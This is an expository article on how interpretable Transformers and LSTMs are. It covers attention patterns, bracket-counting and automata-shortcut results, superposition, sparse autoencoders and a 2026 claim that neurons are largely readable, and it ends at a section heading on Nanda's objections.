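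Replacing softmax with weights that needn't sum to 1 also removes sinks, but *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation harms performance or stability, while gating does not. The evidence for gating covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the models companies now deploy differ from those tested in both context length and architecture.

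Gated attention patterns are cleaner, but a reader also has to check the gate. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.116, so a head can attend sharply to a word and pass on almost nothing. An LSTM poses the same problem when a cell's output gate is nearly closed. However, the reader can inspect the gate's values directly.

### Heads that track grammar

Some heads are still easy to describe. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token. They also tested whether heads follow grammatical relations, taking the word that receives the most attention as the head's answer. They compared these answers with the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

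| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and its noun modifier | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

A few of the 144 heads would match some relation by luck, but luck can't plausibly explain leads of 40 percentage points. The fixed rule is still essential, because without it the head for noun modifiers would look nearly as impressive as the one for objects of prepositions. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% that a hand-written system achieved.

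No single attention head parses whole sentences. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) also found this in BERT and the related model RoBERTa, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* The grammatical information is spread over many heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the attention maps together with word vectors, it found the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words.

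### When to trust a pattern

An attention pattern is most trustworthy when it is concentrated on a few positions, holds across many texts, outperforms a simple positional rule, and falls on vectors of ordinary length. Patterns in early layers are easier to trust because positions there still mostly represent nearby words. In a deep layer, it is safer to say that a head attends to a position than to a word.

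Even if a pattern meets all these conditions, only a causal test can establish whether the model uses the information the head gathers. Clark and colleagues estimated how much BERT's predictions would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to separator tokens had very little effect, even though their weights were very large. Removing a connection is a more direct test, although other heads sometimes compensate.

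*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) applied such a test to multiple-choice questions. Under a causal mask, the answer options can attend to a passage only if the passage comes first. Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8%. When the passage came last, replacing the options' hidden vectors with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0%.

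## Does parallel processing lead to procedures that are harder to recognise?

A causal test can show that a model uses a connection without showing what procedure the connection is part of. People recognise a procedure most easily when it resembles one they would write themselves, and for most tasks on sequences they would go through the items in order. An LSTM has to work this way, but a Transformer processes all positions at once, so it may reach the same answers by a method people wouldn't think to look for.

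### Counting brackets in two ways

Suppose a network reads "(()(" and has to report the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. A single LSTM cell can do this with hand-set weights that keep the forget and input gates at about 1 and make the candidate about +1 for "(" and −1 for ")". The cell then holds about 1, 2, 1 and 2 after each bracket in turn.

An attention head can take an average, though it can't keep a running total. If all its scores are zero, it attends equally to a start token and to every bracket so far. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 0) for "(", (−1, 0) for ")" and (0, 1) for the start token. After "(()(", the first number in the average is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/5 = 2/5 and the second is 1/5. Their ratio is 2, the correct depth. Without the start token, the first number would be 1 for both "(" and "((".

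| Text so far | LSTM cell | Attention weights | Average of +1 and −1 | Start token's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (( | 2 | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| (() | 1 | 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (()( | 2 | 1/5 each | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2 |

The attention pattern would be the same for "))))" or any other four brackets, so it contains no information about them. Someone who checked the value vectors would find the +1 and −1 quickly. But the depth doesn't exist anywhere in the network until a later block computes the ratio.

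Trained Transformers seem to use something similar. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, designed a one-layer Transformer that uses uniform attention to compute depth divided by length, which is enough to check whether brackets balance. The internal values of their trained models correlated strongly with those of this design. They also trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols with two kinds of bracket, each of which had to balance separately, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The LSTM scored 100%, a Transformer with no position encodings scored 93.0%, and Transformers with two common kinds of encoding scored 63.3% and 3.8%. The better result without position encodings also fits the design, because an average over all brackets doesn't depend on their positions.

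### Why matched brackets have to cancel

The task is harder with several types of bracket. A Dyck language consists of strings in which brackets of different types nest correctly, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A bounded Dyck language also limits how deeply the brackets can nest. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a network needs the type of the latest bracket still open. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. A Transformer that worked like this might have a head that always attends to the latest bracket still open.

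Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that earlier researchers had seen such heads. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) had also proved, with two different constructions, that Transformers can handle bounded Dyck languages. Wen and colleagues asked whether to expect the stack-like pattern. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one part of a network at a time.

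Their theory covers Transformers with two layers. A single layer won't do for long texts, since *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that its width would have to grow in proportion to the text, even at a maximum depth of two. Wen and colleagues assume that the first layer works out each bracket's type and depth and passes on nothing else. They then show that a matched pair must leave no trace in the second layer's attention output. The proof borrows from the pumping lemma, a classic argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string:

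1. Take a text that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Let v be the sum that the second attention layer computes at the end.
2. Insert β matched pairs, such as "()", earlier in the text. The correct closing bracket stays the same.
3. If each pair contributes a leftover vector u, the sum becomes v + βu. A normalising step then rescales it to length 1.
4. As β grows, the rescaled vector approaches u/‖u‖, which doesn't depend on which bracket is open. The model would end up treating texts that need different answers alike, so u must be zero.

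For example, let v be (1, 0) when "(" is open and (0, 1) when "[" is open, and let u be (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 inserted pairs the sums are (101, 100) and (100, 101). Rescaling gives (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711), which are almost the same.

This requirement leads to the balance condition:

(a − b)ᵀKᵀQ(c − c′) = 0

Here a and b are the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, and c and c′ are the first layer's vectors for any two closing brackets still inside an open pair. K and Q are the second layer's key and query matrices. The condition means a's score exceeds b's by the same amount whichever closing bracket attends to them, so the ratio of their attention weights is fixed.

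Suppose an opening bracket always gets three times its partner's attention weight, and the partner's value vector is three times as long and points the opposite way. The two cancel at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and also at 0.06 and 0.02, so training can give the pair a lot of attention or hardly any. Under mild assumptions, this cancellation is necessary for perfect prediction at every length. It is also sufficient in a construction with a six-layer feed-forward network after the second attention layer. For models that are nearly perfect on texts of length N, Wen and colleagues proved that the most that can remain uncancelled shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

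Uniform attention meets the condition automatically because every score is zero. A two-layer Transformer can therefore generate the language at any length with uninformative attention patterns. Its first layer finds the depth as in the worked example. Its second layer gives each combination of type and depth its own direction, positive for opening brackets and negative for closing ones, so matched brackets cancel in the average and only unclosed ones remain. The feed-forward network then looks up the type of the unclosed bracket at the current depth. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at uniform, and the models reached over 99% accuracy.

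Looking at weights instead of attention doesn't solve the problem if the analyst looks at one matrix at a time. Wen and colleagues considered a Transformer with random weights that is wider than the model of interest and has four times as many layers. With high probability, it can be made to imitate that model closely by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of its layers do the imitating and the other half pass their input along, and these idle layers can be at any depth. So for any single matrix, there are two ways of setting weights to zero that produce networks with different functions, even though that matrix is the same in both. The proof only shows that such networks exist, and nobody obtains models by pruning a random network in this way. It also extends a general result about pruning random networks, so it is weak evidence that Transformers are worse than LSTMs in this respect.

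### The patterns that training produced

A proof that many solutions exist doesn't show which ones training finds. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained Transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

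To measure how much the patterns differed, they trained each design from 40 random starts and summed the squared differences between the attention weights of two models on the same string. The sum is 2 if two patterns differ in only one row and each puts all of that row's weight on a different token.

| Model | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|
| With position encodings | 2.20 |
| Without position encodings | 2.27 |
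| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The restricted models agreed much more closely, perhaps because the restriction leaves training fewer options. But their patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth.

The random patterns are not an upper limit, since their rows spread attention widely and two sharply focused patterns can differ by much more. This happened in three-layer models, where random patterns scored 3.33:

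| Bracket types, maximum depth | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| 2, 8 | 0.06 | 5.56 | 23.59 |
| 3, 4 | 0.23 | 8.43 | 25.75 |
| 3, 8 | 0.15 | 6.28 | 25.45 |

Attention in the first layers was nearly identical across runs and close to uniform, as one would expect if these layers count brackets. The runs differed more in the later layers, where attention weights also no longer connect single words.

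Clear attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Copying needs no attention, because the residual stream already carries each token to the output. Yet some layers attended only to closing brackets, or avoided one type of bracket, and anyone looking at these patterns would guess that the model was parsing.

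The balance condition was more informative than the attention patterns. The trained models did far worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, and those that violated the condition most tended to do worst. Adding a training penalty for violations improved accuracy on long strings. In repeat experiments on incomplete strings, the correlation disappeared, but the penalty still helped. The condition describes how keys, queries and values work together, which may be why it predicts behaviour that no single heatmap does.

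Wen and colleagues say their results count against reading parts in isolation but don't contradict work that explains a particular model at the level of circuits, the groups of parts that jointly carry out a task. They also acknowledge that readable attention patterns can emerge, but expect them to be infrequent.

### Eight steps in three rounds

Tracking bracket depth means updating a state symbol by symbol, and the finite automata that researchers have extracted from recurrent networks do the same. A Transformer could copy this by using one layer per step, but a text may have thousands of tokens and a model only dozens of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of steps, T.

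They proved that a depth of about log T is always enough. The network merges transitions instead of tracking states. Each input symbol is a rule that maps every state to the next one, and two consecutive rules combine into one. The network can therefore merge neighbouring rules in pairs, round after round, just as the linear updates of modern recurrent models can be merged.

The parity of the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. Each 1 means "flip the parity" and each 0 means "keep it".

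| Method | Intermediate results | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 8 |
| Merging in pairs | 1, 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, then 1 | 3 |
| Counting | five 1s, which is odd | 1 |

Counting is the fastest, because uniform attention can total the 1s in one layer and the feed-forward block can then compute whether the total is odd. All three methods give the right answer, but only the first contains the running parity after every bit. Someone who searched the other two for a stored value that flips at each 1 wouldn't find one and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute parity.

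Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. They had proved that solutions with several incompatible designs were possible, but they didn't try to establish in general which ones the models had learned. They said they could interpret only a few simple models. One of these tracked a player moving left or right along a line with a wall at each end. Some of its attention heads summed the moves and others found the most recent contact with a wall, which agrees with one of the proofs.

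The models' errors also suggest that the Transformers count the 1s and have memorised which totals are odd. A model that works this way should fail on totals that were rare in training. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, the Transformers' accuracy fell on such totals, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. The test doesn't show where in the network the counting happens.

### Two procedures for tracking shuffled objects

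Researchers can recognise a model's procedure more easily when they list the candidate procedures in advance and work out how each would respond to the same tests. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for models that read a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one. They mostly fine-tuned the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a language model.

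The model might apply the rearrangements one by one, with one layer per step. Or it might merge neighbouring rearrangements, as in the parity example, so that after layer l each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2ˡ rearrangements. To test which it does, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original activity at every position up to some point in one layer. If the model merges in pairs, the stretch they must restore to recover the original answer should double with each layer, because information about the first rearrangement moves further along in each round. For eight rearrangements, the stretch should be 1 position at the input and then 2, 4 and 8 positions after successive layers. If the model applies them one by one, the stretch should grow by only one position per layer.

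The models fell into two groups. Some merged throughout. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then merged the remaining information. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step processing. Several kinds of evidence agreed:

| Test | Models that only merge | Models that compute parity first |
|---|---|---|
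| Restoring activity | Stretch doubles with depth | Same, plus a middle region that restores everything except parity |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails until the last layer, or throughout | Succeeds in early layers |
| Attention patterns | Tree-shaped in later layers | Early heads attend to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps |
| Longer sequences | Parity and order fail at the same length | Order fails sooner than parity |

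Attention patterns were informative here, unlike in the bracket models, but the researchers knew what to look for and could compare the patterns with causal tests.

The order of the training data alone could determine which procedure a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures. Pythia models usually learned pure merging if they had already learned to predict ordinary text, and usually computed parity first if they hadn't. Model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also make a model adopt the parity method by training it on parity beforehand.

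Li and colleagues note that a model using a procedure must pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the model uses it. They also don't fully explain how the remaining information merges in the models that compute parity first. This step differs between runs and may involve memorised cases. It is also unknown whether language models track the people and objects in a story this way.

### Updating beliefs without a running belief

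Attention can also approximate a step-by-step calculation that it cannot perform exactly. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Each state has a token it emits most often, and at every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found that a linear map can extract such beliefs from a Transformer's residual stream.

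Bayes' rule needs the previous belief, which a single attention layer doesn't have. The layer can only add up separate contributions from the tokens:

belief at d ≈ π + Σₛ [P(state at d | token at s) − π]

π is the belief before any token arrives, and the sum runs over positions s up to d. The influence of the past decays at a steady rate, so a token n places back should count (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the current one. For x = 0.15, the factors are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The measured attention weights decayed at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The value vectors encoded the tokens' identity and pointed to the corners of a triangle with one corner per hidden state.

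Separate contributions give only an approximate belief. If each state produces its favourite token 60% of the time and the same token keeps appearing, the probability of the matching state is as follows:

| Times the token has appeared | Sum of separate contributions | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% |
| 3 | 83% | 79% |

The feed-forward block corrects the difference. Piotrowski and colleagues saw that it stretches and compresses the attention layer's output into the right shape, but haven't fully characterised how.

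The theory also made a prediction that would be hard to reach by looking at heatmaps. If x is more than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative and a token's influence should change sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head shouldn't be enough to produce this. Models with one head did perform worse. In models with two heads, the heads learned to write in opposite directions, which together produced the alternating influence.

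This account of an attention layer is nearly complete, but it covers only one layer and a vocabulary of three tokens. The match also weakened when the tokens revealed much more or much less about the hidden states. As with addition on a circle, the researchers could recognise the procedure because they already knew the mathematics of the ideal solution, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Telling whether two models work alike

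If the same training can produce different procedures, an explanation of one model may not hold for another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two models' procedures without explaining either. The method produces variants of each model that share its procedure by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. If the two models use similar procedures, one model's internal activity should be about as similar to the other's as to that of its own variants.

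They tested this on six hand-written Transformer programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. With 100 variants of each program, the method correctly matched variants of the same program. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between different sorting programs was 0.43, while the similarity between sorting and duplicate-finding programs was 0.01.

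Sun and Toneva also cite recent work by Méloux and colleagues showing that one circuit can fit several high-level algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A circuit-level account avoids the mistakes of interpreting attention heads one at a time, but other accounts may also fit.

### Do LSTMs vary as much?

LSTMs trained on the same task can differ too, as the 20 Italian LSTMs did in how they encoded grammatical number.

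Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). For each of three simple tasks, they trained 2,880 networks of four recurrent types, including LSTMs. The arrangement of the networks' states varied considerably with the architecture and the activation function, but the fixed points and the routes between them were much more alike. For example, a typical network trained to remember three yes-or-no values had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination. The results overstate the agreement a little, because the researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were under 10% of the total.

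Other work found more variety. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), trained LSTMs and GRUs all kept their states near a ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied a lot. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and training objective. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised new networks for resembling earlier ones and obtained solutions that used no fixed points to store information. Standard training hadn't found these solutions, which suggests that it favours a narrower range than the architecture permits.

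So LSTMs, like Transformers, can learn different solutions to the same task. But the evidence for LSTMs is weaker. It consists mostly of differences in how networks encode a shared mechanism, and none of these studies proves that an LSTM has the kind of freedom that the balance condition gives to attention. No study here compares how much solutions vary in LSTMs and Transformers on the same task with the same measure.

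The architectures differ in where they have to represent bracket depth. An LSTM's state is its only record of the text, so an LSTM that handles brackets correctly must be in different states after reading "(" and "((". Its state contains the depth after every symbol, however the depth is encoded. A Transformer's vector for the same position has to distinguish the two cases only in the last layer, and later positions can't attend to that layer's output. They must recompute the depth from earlier layers, which may contain only averages or merged fragments. An observer of an LSTM therefore knows when to look for the running state, but not how to decode it. Standard probes can fail badly at decoding, as they did with the GRUs that stored symbols by size.

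## Do the neurons of large Transformers have readable meanings?

A probe can find only the properties a researcher thought to look for. The alternative is to work out what makes each of a network's units respond. In a Transformer, the natural units to study are the neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models and explored a possible reason.

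### More features than dimensions

In this work, a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap. This causes interference, since an active feature makes the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. If most features are absent from most inputs, overlapping features rarely occur together and the interference does little harm.

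Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to check by hand. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by how important each feature is.

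Suppose W represents three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If b is zero, the output for A is ReLU(A − 0.5B − 0.5C), and the outputs for B and C follow the same pattern.

| Input (A, B, C) | Stored numbers | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
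|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly because ReLU removes the negative interference. Two features at full strength each come out at half strength, a weak feature disappears beside a strong one, and all three features together cancel out.

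An alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always guess the average for C. If each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the alternative. At p = 0.5, the triangle has the larger error (0.56 versus 0.25). The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller.

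The trained networks behaved consistently with this logic. With five features and two dimensions, they kept only the two most important features when features were dense, and stored more when features were sparse. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition began with the less important features, which at first formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

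Real layers have many more dimensions than a plane, so directions in them can overlap much less. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But real features don't point in random directions, nobody knows how many there are, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

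Each of the triangle's two stored numbers is polysemantic when read on its own. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Superposition therefore produces polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two features lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each of the two neurons responds to both features, but this isn't superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them.

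### Superposition in recurrent networks

The argument depends on sparse features, fewer dimensions than features, and a nonlinear function that can filter out interference. None of these involves attention, so the argument should apply to LSTMs as well. An LSTM may even have less room for features than a Transformer, because its state has to store information about past inputs as well as the current one.

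*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a direct test of this by Sharma and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to reproduce each feature after a delay. In a linear recurrence with matrix A, a feature that entered along the direction w lies along Aˢw after s steps, so its direction changes at every step. A network that has to store d features for τ steps must therefore keep d(τ + 1) items apart. For three features and a delay of four steps, this is 15 items, and much of the analysis used a state of only two numbers. When more features had to share this state, the networks tended either to keep a feature for the whole delay or to drop it. Networks with a ReLU inside the recurrence could also use it to suppress old contents.

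Sharma and colleagues studied three types of network, but none was an LSTM, which has another way to clear out old items, its forget gate. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analysed mathematically how accurately a recurrent network can retrieve a sequence of tokens stored on top of one another, but it too is about networks simpler than LSTMs. The nearest evidence from gated networks comes from the small GRUs that stored symbols by size. None of this evidence suggests that LSTM cells are protected from polysemanticity.

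### Looking for features instead of neurons

If features overlap, a researcher should look for their directions and stop expecting each neuron to have a meaning. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations x of the first. In the standard form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, it computes

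f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The vector f usually has many more entries than x. Each entry measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction, so W₂ works as a dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, λ times the total activity in f, pushes most entries of f to zero.

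The triangle shows why the penalty helps. When only B is present, the stored numbers are (−0.5, 0.87). With a dictionary containing the three true directions, this is 1 × B, for a total activity of 1. With a dictionary made of the two axes, each in both directions, it is 0.5 of one entry plus 0.87 of another, for a total of 1.37. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the first has a smaller penalty. The penalty can't guarantee the right dictionary in general, because it favors short descriptions whether or not the network works that way.

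The first results on language models were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that automated methods rated these features as more interpretable than directions from other techniques. Researchers could also use the features to locate the parts causally responsible for an answer more precisely than with earlier decompositions, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the method to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that researchers had missed when they examined single neurons.

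Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in a 2024 study that is also available as the paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own feature. Claude presumably knows of the other boroughs too, so even 34 million features probably left out much of what the model represents.

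### Why enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded

A dictionary of features can be readable and still reproduce the network's activations poorly. Researchers can test this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with the best autoencoders of the time reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had reported the damage as a change in prediction error, which made it look small because each further reduction in error takes more computing power. Studying a circuit of features requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which can make the damage worse.

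In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated pipeline rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is possible because even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Paris". A readable label may therefore reflect regularities in the text, and isn't enough to show that the network learned the feature.

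In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features helped detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. Simple linear probes on the ordinary activations generalised better than probes built from autoencoder features, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider disappointment with the method in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundancy and hidden polysemanticity among the features, although the method was meant to remove polysemanticity.

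These results don't refute superposition, since an imperfect tool can fail even if superposition is real, but they did make neurons look more promising to study. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

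On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including work Cammarata had co-written. Cammarata presented this as a working hypothesis.

The essay begins with the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks detects a V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because anyone can find something in common between two pictures after the fact, but the V shape also fits pictures that weren't in the original puzzle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability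 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

A second argument comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and now rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where superposition would predict mixtures of unrelated things. If the same holds for LSTMs, a small LSTM should have cells with broad but coherent meanings rather than the mixtures superposition predicts.

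Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows offshoots during training, and those grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows naturally from the one before, though the finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who hadn't seen the steps. In another example from Cammarata's essay, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali also contained "pr" words.

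### What the percentages count

The figures that drew most attention suggest an enormous jump.

| Estimate | Model | Units examined | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activity well enough | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small offshoots | About 90% |

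Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata puts about 7% at two related jobs and only 2% to 4% at not yet understood.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the type of neuron that recent models use, whose activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value. If the gate contributes 3, a second value of 2 gives an activation of 6, and a second value of −2 gives −6. These activations multiply the neuron's output vector w, so they push the residual stream in opposite directions, 6w and −6w. The positive and negative directions are called the neuron's poles, and each may have its own meaning. GPT-2's neurons use a function that never falls below about −0.17, so in practice they have only a positive pole.

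Counting poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations) separately makes a model look more interpretable than counting whole neurons does. A neuron that responded positively to shipwrecks and negatively to cake recipes would count as two poles with one meaning each, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles had one meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one meaning at each pole, and some of those would still combine two unrelated meanings.

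The two GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model, but they measure different things. In 2023, Cammarata and other OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron from examples, then predict the neuron's activity from that explanation alone. A neuron passed only if the predictions matched its real activity closely enough. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail if its explanation was clumsy or its weaker responses were hard to predict. Sampling error is a minor concern, since with 500 neurons it would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. Better tools may well explain much of the rise, but because the criterion also changed, it is impossible to say how much. Mowshowitz likewise denies that the essay demonstrated a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

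Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One judge might call these responses an offshoot of the main meaning, while another might call them a second meaning. Karpathy used a different standard for his estimate of roughly 5% for LSTM cells, so we would learn little about the two architectures by comparing it with the 70% or the 90%.

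### Nanda's objections

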